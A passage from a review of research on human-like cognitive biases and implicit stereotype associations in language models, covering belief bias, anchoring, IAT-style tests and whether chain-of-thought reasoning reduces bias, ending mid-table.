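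*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on new arguments of this kind, written so that no model could have seen them in training. All five models, like the people, did better when the believable answer was also the logical one, mostly because they called believable conclusions valid whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. On much easier inferences (if puddles are bigger than seas, are seas smaller than puddles?), belief had no significant effect on the accuracy of either the people or the models.

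Models also resembled people on individual questions, tending to get wrong the arguments that people found hard. They were more confident on questions that people answered faster, even after the researchers allowed for the type of question and whether the answer was right. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of a model's two likeliest answers, which is about the closest a model comes to a response time. On the card puzzle, however, people tended to turn over the two cards that the rule mentions, while models did so less often and were more likely to choose a card to which the rule did not apply.

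With memorization of the test items ruled out, two explanations for belief bias remain, and Lampinen and colleagues don't choose between them. Models may copy the bad inferences that people write down. Or they may favor believable conclusions because doing so improves their predictions, since most of the text they learn to predict is believable. Similarly, a person who trusts plausible conclusions will be right most of the time in daily life. The second explanation makes belief bias a heuristic in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. The two explanations may overlap, because people also learn ways of reasoning from other people.

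To separate them, researchers would have to change a model's training data, for example by removing faulty arguments but keeping the believable statements. Lampinen and colleagues proposed experiments of this general kind but did not run any.

### Which stage of training produces the error?

The closest study to such an experiment examines a later stage of training. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training when a developer trains a model on instructions paired with good answers.

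One of their tests was for the certainty effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in choices between gambles. People offered either a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars or a 25% chance of 3,000 tend to choose the first, which is worth slightly more on average (800 dollars against 750). If both chances are multiplied by four, the choice is between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. The average values keep the same proportion, but most people now choose the certain 3,000. The bias score is again the rate in the treatment minus the rate in the control, so a model that picks the option favoured by the bias 90% of the time in the treatment and 70% in the control scores 0.20.

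The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on the certainty effect, and davinci-003, a tuned descendant, scored 0.67. The score of Mistral, a smaller open model, rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with tuning. Belief bias increased similarly. An obvious explanation is that the models learned human errors from the answers used for tuning, which people wrote or rated.

But a low score before tuning can also mean that a model was not really answering the question. When asked to choose between products, the original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option regardless of price, so the test could not show whether it misjudged prices. Within the GPT-3 family, belief bias increased along with accuracy at logic. This matches Hagendorff and colleagues' finding that the weakest models seldom gave the tempting answer.

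In a follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether the biases come mainly from the tuning data by swapping that data between models. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on their own and each other's instruction sets, repeated this with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the tuning data were not the main source. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern.

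The models group by pretraining, but only loosely. On a measure that reaches 1 for perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers everything fixed before tuning. Tuning also pushed OLMo's certainty effect below zero, opposite to the human direction. Still, if models imitate human errors, they seem to learn most of them from general text rather than from the answers in the tuning set.

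### Inventories of biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models, and found each bias in at least some of the models. The tests place the model in an invented job, such as quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company. A typical test asks what percentage of a budget to allocate. The version with an anchor first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Because the scenarios are new, the models are unlikely to be repeating remembered answers, and the comparison with a neutral version guards against a model that tends to give high numbers anyway. The models could still be imitating people, though, since training text contains many examples of people haggling from a first offer.

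Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 new scenario templates written with psychologists. They report bias-consistent answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In one of their illustrations, the choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first has an 89% success rate. Larger models tended to show less bias. More detailed prompts usually reduced bias too, though they made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that the situation might explain.

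The percentages need careful interpretation because Knipper and colleagues count the share of biased answers without subtracting the share given on a neutral version. A model that chose between the two surgeons at random would score 50%. Some of the answers they count as biased are also defensible. In another example, one person is an electrician and the other a therapist, and guessing that the one in overalls is the electrician counts as biased, though most people would call that a fair guess. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to models in use in late 2026.

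Neither inventory shows that models' errors are usually human-like. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* sorted wrong answers by whether they matched a known human error, and most did not. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like errors, but they were only 21.7% of all its responses. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave human-like responses, right or wrong, only 8.3% of the time.

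The pattern also varies by bias and by language. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. When asked how common certain words are, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. On a version of the card puzzle, they mostly did better than the human control group, and only ChatGPT in Russian showed the human tendency to look for confirming cases. To find out whether a model has a particular human bias, a developer has to test for it in the language the model will use. Working from a list of human biases, the bank would check its model for anchoring and framing effects, but it would have no reason to check for the effect of a choir.

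## Can tests of implicit association be carried over to models?

Researchers who look for implicit bias in language models have borrowed from the test psychologists use most, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. In one version, names of flowers and insects appear on a screen one at a time, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. The person presses one key for flowers and pleasant words, and another for insects and unpleasant words. When the experimenter swaps the pairing so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words, people slow down. Many people, including some who say they believe in racial equality, also slow down when Black faces share a key with pleasant words.

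The score is a standardised difference in reaction time:

$$D = \frac{M_{\text{mismatched}} - M_{\text{matched}}}{SD}$$

$M$ is the mean time for each pairing, and $SD$, the standard deviation, measures how much the person's times vary. A hypothetical person who averages 850 milliseconds on the mismatched pairing and 750 on the matched one, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4. *Neural Patterns of the Implicit Association Test* attributes the delay to overriding an automatic tendency to put matching concepts together.

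### What do the sorting times measure?

Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji argued that past experience can influence people's behaviour in ways they may not discover by introspection. *Implicit association tests for all* recounts that they wanted a way to measure such influences in individuals. For years, most researchers therefore took a high score to reveal the person's own unconscious attitude.

If an implicit association test (IAT) measures an attitude, its score should be about as stable as that attitude. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their two scores correlated at only 0.44, while their stated racial preferences correlated at 0.88. Yet the group's average score hardly changed.

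Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that implicit association tests measure anything implicit, or that they usefully improve predictions of behaviour once researchers have people's own reports. Greenwald and other defenders of the tests point to a meta-analysis in which scores did predict behaviour, and argue that a statistically small effect can matter a great deal across a society. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports both positions and advises against using the test to label any individual as racist or sexist.

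Another view is that the scores reflect the society people live in. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on individual attitudes, though they allow that a score may reflect both attitudes and society. This view would explain why the group average stayed steady while individual scores changed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* describes a possible mechanism, in which people automatically track which things occur together, whatever they believe about them. Programs that learn word meanings only from which words appear near each other in ordinary text show many of the same associations as people, so the associations are in the text, though people may also acquire them in other ways.

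The environmental view makes it easier to carry the test over to language models, which learn from patterns in text. But it also makes a high score less informative, because the score may reflect the training text more than any hidden preference in the model.

### Sorting words without a clock

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, kept the sorting and dropped the timing. They gave a model a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, along with two names such as Ben and Julia, and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

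$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{career}} + p_{\text{family}} - 1$$

where $p_{\text{career}}$ is the share of career words that the model gave to Ben and $p_{\text{family}}$ is the share of family words that it gave to Julia. If Ben gets six of the seven career words and Julia gets five of the seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. The maximum is 1, and a complete reversal of the stereotype scores −1. A model that wrote "Ben" after every word would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a simple preference for one name doesn't count as a stereotype. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 0.58 here, but the paper's own examples divide by the length of each list.)

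Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. The strongest biases were about race, where models linked the word "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. In one example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. In another, it gave five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", for a score of 0.43. Models also linked women with the home and powerlessness, and linked disability and old age with negative words. They showed no bias on Asian or Hispanic names, and on sexual orientation the bias favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

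GPT-4 did well on direct questions. On a benchmark of questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also rejected blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when it had to assign a married couple to lead two workshops, it tended to give the management workshop to Ben and the wedding workshop to Julia. We would expect this contrast from the comparison with people.

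It's less clear that the contrast has the same cause as in people. Bai and colleagues liken post-training to the way societies teach people not to express bigotry while the old associations persist. A simpler explanation is that post-training included many blunt questions about prejudice and few word lists, so the model learned how to answer only the blunt questions. That wouldn't require a separate, automatic kind of processing. The word test also doesn't rule out a deliberate answer. A person with unlimited time and the same list might guess that the experimenter wanted the stereotype and supply it on purpose. Bai and colleagues say their work doesn't explain the mechanism, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with human IAT scores.

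Later models still show these associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning*, which used 15 of the stereotypes, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 when they answered without reasoning. The researchers then tried words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. The four models tested rated such words about equally pleasant, yet on average they still matched words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Prejudice against a social group can't explain this result, so the test evidently detects patterns of usage, some of which are stereotypes.

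### Do the scores predict decisions?

To test whether word associations matter in practice, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision in the same prompt. The odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the word-list score. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of such a decision would be about 73% at a score of 1.

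This link may be partly an effect of the prompt. GPT-4 made the decision with its own word list still in the prompt, and a model that has just written "management – Ben" may continue the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, which makes them less like real decisions.

The bias also shrank when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It responded favourably 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% when asked whether they should study the humanities. The bank's model rates each application separately, so its word-association score might not predict its ratings well.

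### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, object that a word list captures only what a model produces, not how efficiently the model processes it. They consider efficiency the feature of automaticity that the human IAT measures best, so their version counts reasoning tokens instead of measuring reaction time.

Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two categories, then gives a rule for pairing them. The matched condition pairs men with career and women with family, and the mismatched condition reverses this. The model then sorts a single name, such as Steve, and answers with just the category. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five reasoning models, with 20 wordings of the question and 12,920 prompts per model. Every prompt was a fresh conversation, so no practice carried over between prompts.

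They express the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two mean token counts divided by their pooled standard deviation, which makes it similar in form to the human score. On the career test, OpenAI's o3-mini used 69.8 tokens on average for the matched rule and 98.6 for the mismatched one. The pooled standard deviation was about 49.9, so

$$d = \frac{98.6 - 69.8}{49.9} \approx 0.58$$

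By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the model wrote more when the rule broke the usual association.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
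| White and Black names, pleasant or unpleasant (version 1) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| White and Black names (version 2) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| White and Black names (version 3) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Men and women, career or family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Men and women, mathematics or arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
| Men and women, science or arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
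| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Four of the models mostly followed the human pattern, using more tokens for mismatched rules. The difference was statistically significant in nine tests for o3-mini, in eight each for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, and in at least nine for Qwen-3 8B, whose result on age is doubtful. On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens for mismatched rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the pattern for flowers, instruments and age, but wrote more for the *matched* rule in the other seven tests.

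Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely reason Claude wrote more under the matched rules, but they leave the mechanism open. Claude discussed whether the task was about bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read, and it mentioned the IAT by name in 16%. But it mentioned the IAT more often under the mismatched rules, so recognising the test doesn't explain why it wrote more under the matched ones.

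Some models also refused to answer, almost always in the race tests. Claude refused 21% of all prompts, mostly under the matched rule, while o3-mini refused 6%, mostly under the mismatched one. Lee and Lai interpret o3-mini's refusals as resistance to content that breaks stereotypes, which they find worrying. However, the mismatched rule also tells the model to classify White people as unpleasant, and o3-mini may have been refusing to do that. Refusals were longer than ordinary answers, so Lee and Lai left them out of the figures above.

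### Does more text mean more effort?

A longer chain of thought uses more computation, but a model may write more for reasons that have little to do with overcoming an association.

The simplest explanation is that the instruction is odd. Suppose the rule puts flowers with "unpleasant" and the prompt then asks which category best fits "tulip". The rule gives one answer and the ordinary meaning of the question gives another, so the model has to work out which the user wants. Both give the same answer under the matched rule. A careful reader would also need longer for the mismatched version, whereas someone taking the human test knows exactly which key goes with which category. This confusion could explain why flowers and weapons produced such large effects in most of the models. Some of Lee and Lai's 20 wordings remind the model to follow the instruction and others don't, so they could check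 whether the reminder narrows the gap, but they report only the overall difference, after adjusting for wording.

A safety check could also make the text longer. Even under the matched rule, o3-mini used about 330 tokens on the first set of White and Black names and 64 on flowers and insects. The subject made far more difference than the pairing, which raised the count for those names from 330 to 522. Lee and Lai couldn't read o3-mini's reasoning to see whether the extra text was about the names or about whether to answer at all. This matters because o3-mini had by far the largest race effects. In DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, whose reasoning they could read, the race effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.43.

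Some models are wordier than others. Comparing each model with itself removes that difference, but not the effect of writing habits that depend on the rule, such as restating an unusual instruction or checking the answer twice.

Three of the models showed no clear difference in reasoning length on the illness test, which suggests that reversing a rule does not by itself lengthen reasoning. The rule has to contradict something the model has learned. For example, an instruction to treat weapons as pleasant does this only if the model has learned to associate weapons with unpleasant things. Lee and Lai's test therefore gives evidence of learned associations, including some stereotypes, but much weaker evidence that those associations operate automatically.

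The human IAT puts people under time pressure to limit deliberation. A reasoning model has no such pressure, and it deliberates in the tokens it generates. The rule also fixes the correct answer, so the test detects changes in the length of the reasoning. In the loan example, by contrast, the choir changes the rating and the reasoning doesn't mention it. Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a tight token limit, which would bring it closer to the human version.

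### Do people and models share a structure behind bias?

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, compare how people and models organise their knowledge of words. They built three networks of linked words. The first links each of about 12,000 words to the words people think of when they see it, so "doctor" might be linked to "hospital". They treat these free associations as a stand-in for System 1 and the other two networks as stand-ins for System 2. One of those links words to the words in their definitions, and the other links them to synonyms, opposites and broader or narrower categories. They then prompted two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for the same kinds of material and built matching networks.

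To measure gender bias, they simulated a signal that starts at one word and spreads along the links. If more of the signal reaches "doctor" from "man" than from "woman", the network associates doctors with men. They did this for 172 words about character, professions, home and career, and arts and science.

In the human networks, stereotypes were strongest in the free associations and much weaker in the definitions and categories, on all four topics. The models showed no consistent drop. In Llama's definitions, for example, professions as a group were closer to men and character traits were closer to women, regardless of which sex the stereotype linked them to. The three human networks also had clearly different structures, while the models' associations and categories overlapped so much that the researchers could merge them with little loss. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which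 has none, a model would tend to give an association such as "table".

Abramski and colleagues conclude that the structure behind bias differs between people and these models. They suggest that in people, knowledge of definitions and categories helps to limit stereotypes, and the two models lack an equivalent. This would be a serious problem for the comparison with dual-process theory, because System 2 in a model would have nothing comparable to draw on.

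The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The "human" definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English, and not from the people who supplied the associations. A reference work can define a nurse without mentioning women even if most of its users picture a woman. It can also introduce its own slant, and Abramski and colleagues suspect that WordNet's categories lean male partly because "man" can mean all of humanity. The models' networks came from their answers to prompts, and those answers can change with the prompts' wording. The study also tested only two small models. A fairer comparison would use definitions written by ordinary people, since some of them might well call a nurse "she".

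## Does more reasoning remove the bias, as the comparison predicts?

If a hidden bias in a model works like a fast default answer in a person, and a chain of thought works like deliberation, the bias should shrink as the chain gets longer. For example, if a bank's model gives a loan applicant an extra point for singing in a choir, that point should disappear once the model has written a few hundred words about income, debts and repayment.

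Only the popular version of dual-process theory predicts that more reasoning removes bias, so a failed prediction wouldn't refute Evans and Stanovich's version. But the popular version is the one that would justify turning on a model's reasoning to make it fairer.

### Thirty questions and four limits

Kraishan ran the most direct test, using 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring and the availability heuristic, both mentioned earlier, along with the framing effect (choosing differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses), loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

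Seven models from four families answered the questions on scales of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so he compared them with related models that don't, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. He set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and asked every question ten times in each version, for a total of 12,350 calls.

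Kraishan's score, $s = k(\mu_T - \mu_C)/(n - 1)$, expresses the shift in the average answer as a share of the scale. Suppose a model's average answer on a 7-point scale is 4.2 when the question contains a high anchor and 3.0 when it doesn't, and people's answers would also rise, so $k = 1$. Then $s = (4.2 - 3.0)/6 = 0.2$. If the anchor had lowered the average to 1.8, the score would be −0.2, because the irrelevant number would have shifted the model's answers just as far but in the opposite direction to people's. Kraishan therefore reports both the signed score and its size, $|s|$.

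### No sign of a decline

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. The average size of the score was 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.299 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning and 0.243 without, and 0.301 for the Qwen model with reasoning and 0.287 for the one without. The Claude average was also higher with reasoning. Across the four families, the average was 0.031 higher with reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so a large average reduction on these questions is unlikely.

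Kraishan had to check how much the models actually wrote before testing whether longer reasoning does better than shorter. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens at each limit.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
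| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan sent all his calls through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. For Claude, the reasoning limit worked as a ceiling, and average use was far below it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits, going over the 1,024-token one in 79% and 52% of calls respectively. For GPT-5.1, the service converts a limit into an effort level, and the three positive limits produced practically the same amount of reasoning. Plotting GPT-5.1's bias against those three limits would therefore reveal little about how more reasoning affects it.

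Kraishan therefore estimated how the score $|s|$ changed with each doubling of the tokens a model used. Claude's score rose by an estimated 0.003 per doubling, which he could not distinguish from zero. Going from no reasoning to 620 tokens counts as about 9.3 doublings on his scale, so the estimated rise over that range is only about 0.03. GPT-5.1's score rose with reasoning in one of his two analyses, but this mostly reflects the difference between no reasoning and about 118 tokens.

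He found no reliable trend for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 either, but this is weaker evidence because both models always reasoned at some length and the two analyses gave trends in opposite directions. Claude is the only model in which the limits produced several different amounts of reasoning, so most of the evidence about length comes from it.

### Biases that run backwards

The signed scores show that only anchoring moved the models in the direction it moves people. The p-values in this table account for Kraishan testing six biases at once.

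| Bias | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |

Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment had negative averages in all seven models, but only the framing result is statistically reliable. Loss aversion has a larger average than framing but a weaker statistical result, because the size of the shift varied across its five questions. Testing more models or repeating the questions gives a better estimate of how models respond to those five questions, but it doesn't remove the effect of an oddly worded scenario. Kraishan therefore counts each bias as five independent observations, which is too few to establish a modest effect.

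He suggests that post-training may have pushed the models past neutrality. For loss aversion, he notes that always picking the option with the highest average payoff would also give a negative score, which makes the score hard to interpret as a bias. If correct arithmetic produces a score far from zero, reasoning could raise $|s|$ by improving a model's arithmetic. Because loss aversion has the largest average score of the six biases, the overall averages are weaker evidence against the prediction than they seem. The separate results for each bias are more useful. None of the six changed reliably with the number of tokens, including anchoring, where the error is clear.

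A researcher could also misread the reversed scores as evidence that reasoning helps. As Claude and GPT-5.1 used more tokens, their signed scores moved slightly further from the human direction. A test that counted only human-like errors would record this as an improvement. Kraishan cites Knipper and colleagues' finding that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models, and points out that a model can avoid the human error and still change its answer when the frame changes.

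### Restating the number, or asking for several

Kraishan also tried to reduce anchoring by adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five questions, by 0.015 on average, which is roughly 9% of 0.163. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .057), and one model, DeepSeek-V3, became more anchored. He considers the instruction easy to add and worth testing.

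The contrast with longer reasoning is suggestive at most, since neither the instruction nor the extra tokens had a reliable effect.

Another simple remedy is to ask for several estimates and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this on factual questions, using anchors 1.5 times too high or too low that supposedly came from a random-number generator. Jhang's index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to it:

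$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

When Qwen3-8B gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its index fell from 0.946 to 0.338. This means its estimate after the high anchor went from about 2.15 times its estimate after the low anchor to about 1.3 times. But the index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Jhang presents these figures as descriptions rather than confirmed effects. They suggest that a remedy can reduce anchoring in a strongly anchored model but increase it in one that was hardly anchored.

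Earlier studies that Jhang reviews also had mixed results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang and colleagues reported weaker anchoring in reasoning models, as did Takenami and colleagues in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted despite step-by-step prompts and instructions to ignore the anchor number.

### Stereotypes, where reasoning sometimes helps

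The best evidence for the prediction comes from tests of stereotypes. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones gave models the word-association test, whose score reaches 1 when a model sorts every word according to the stereotype. They ran it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
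|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

On a list of 14 words, Claude's change would be a drop from about 11 stereotyped choices to about 8, where an even split is 7. The GPT result is harder to interpret because it compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in more than their reasoning. Llama has no reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. The Claude and Gemini comparisons are the cleanest because each uses one model with reasoning on or off, and their results were opposite.

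The effect also depended on the stereotype. Reasoning made the most difference to associations between race and guilt, followed by those between gender and careers. It made almost no difference to associations with skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have ordinary uses unrelated to people, whereas linking Black people with guilt is a widely recognised prejudice.

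Their second experiment again used the neutral words, such as "restore", that models tend to match with pleasant or unpleasant ones. If reasoning made models override learned associations in general, it should have weakened these associations too. Reasoning produced no significant change in any model (p = .31 overall), and the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly.

Apsel and Jones suggest learned norms as a possible explanation. Developers train models to avoid expressing prejudice, but have no reason to train them not to match "restore" with "peace". Reasoning may let a model apply what it has learned about stereotypes. Developers may have taught Claude and Gemini this differently, which would explain why Claude changed and Gemini didn't. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model applies the norm from the start or produces a stereotyped answer and then revises it.

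Matching "restore" with "peace" isn't really a mistake, though, so even a careful person might see nothing to correct. The second experiment therefore counts against the idea that reasoning suppresses every association, but it doesn't rule out deliberation that corrects an answer only when there is a reason to. Whether more reasoning helps the bank may then depend on whether its model has learned a norm that applies. The model has probably learned that religion should not affect a loan, but it may not have learned any such norm about choirs.

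### When the right answer is "cannot be determined"

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested gender bias with multiple-choice questions that don't contain enough information to answer. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an answer that reversed the stereotype, and a version of "cannot be determined", which was always correct. Five open models answered the questions both directly and after the instruction "Let's think step by step." The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with that instruction on four benchmarks.

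| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43 → 76 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 40 | 46 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 60 → 60 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 97 | 95 → 93 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 → 100 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 69 | 92 → 90 |
| QwQ-32B | 97 → 99 | 85 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 78 → 77 |

Reasoning helped most where a model had often guessed. The Qwen models declined to answer most of the time without reasoning, and reasoning tended to make them choose a side. QwQ, the only one of the five trained specifically to reason, lost 17 percentage points on SocioEconomicQA. On StereoSet it declined as often as it had without reasoning, but when it chose a side, it favoured the stereotype about twice as strongly.

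Pearman and colleagues also classified about 27,000 chains of thought. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. Correct answers were associated with an acknowledgement in the chain that the question lacked information. They attribute much of the improvement to familiarity with the benchmarks, because openly biased statements appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, which came out after the models' training data ended. But Llama and Mistral improved on SocioEconomicQA too, so familiarity can't fully explain the improvement.

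They also found that a small classifier could usually predict the type of answer from the model's internal representations, whether or not the model had reasoned. They conclude that the bias remains inside the model. However, the classifier may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give, and the representations would contain that answer even if reasoning had changed how the model reached it.

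### Shopping agents and nudges

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any options. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested two nudges on agents, models that operate a web browser for a user. Each of 3,600 agents bought six products from a simulated grocery shop, choosing between two options each time. In one condition, the shop had preselected one option. In another, it labelled one option as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so agents unaffected by it would choose the nudged product half the time.

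They classed the preselected option as a nudge that works automatically and the satisfaction label as one that works through reflection, so they predicted that reasoning would weaken the first and strengthen the second. Across six models, high reasoning effort lowered the share of agents that kept the preselected option from about 92% to 86% and raised the share that followed the label from about 96% to 98%.

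These averages combine very different results from individual models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected option 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the bias. This is the clearest support for the prediction in any of these experiments. The effect of the label grew with reasoning mainly in smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91% to 99%. Halimeh and colleagues note that the effect may have had little room to grow in larger models, and they treat the pattern by model size as exploratory.

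Following the label may not be a bias. A shopper with no other reason to prefer one brand of pasta might sensibly choose the one that satisfied more customers. If so, reasoning improved the agents' use of evidence in one condition and reduced their reliance on an arbitrary default in the other. Classifying effects this way also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain a rise in an effect as well as a fall. To predict how reasoning would change the choir effect, a researcher would first have to decide whether the choir works automatically or as apparent evidence of reliability.

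### Choosing between identical options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show what a bias looks like when a model has no chance to reason. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios in a single token, which they compare to System 1. Some questions offered the same portfolio twice, as option A and option B. A model without a position bias would give each label the same probability. The researchers measured this with an index:

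$$R = 1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The index is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0 when the model always chooses the same label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, GPT-4o 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.000. Yet after the researchers corrected for position, every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio that was better on both risk and return.

Always choosing A does no harm when A and B are identical. It could matter when the options are nearly equal, as in a decision on a borderline loan application. Buchanan and Foster tested the models without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning would reduce the bias. Repeating the test with reasoning on and nearly equal portfolios would help answer that question, because the model would have a small but real difference to find.

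### How far each result reaches

The table sets out the conditions behind each result.

| Source | Task | Models | Reasoning compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 30 management scenarios, six biases | Seven, from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families | None, and averages per question of up to about 3,400 tokens |
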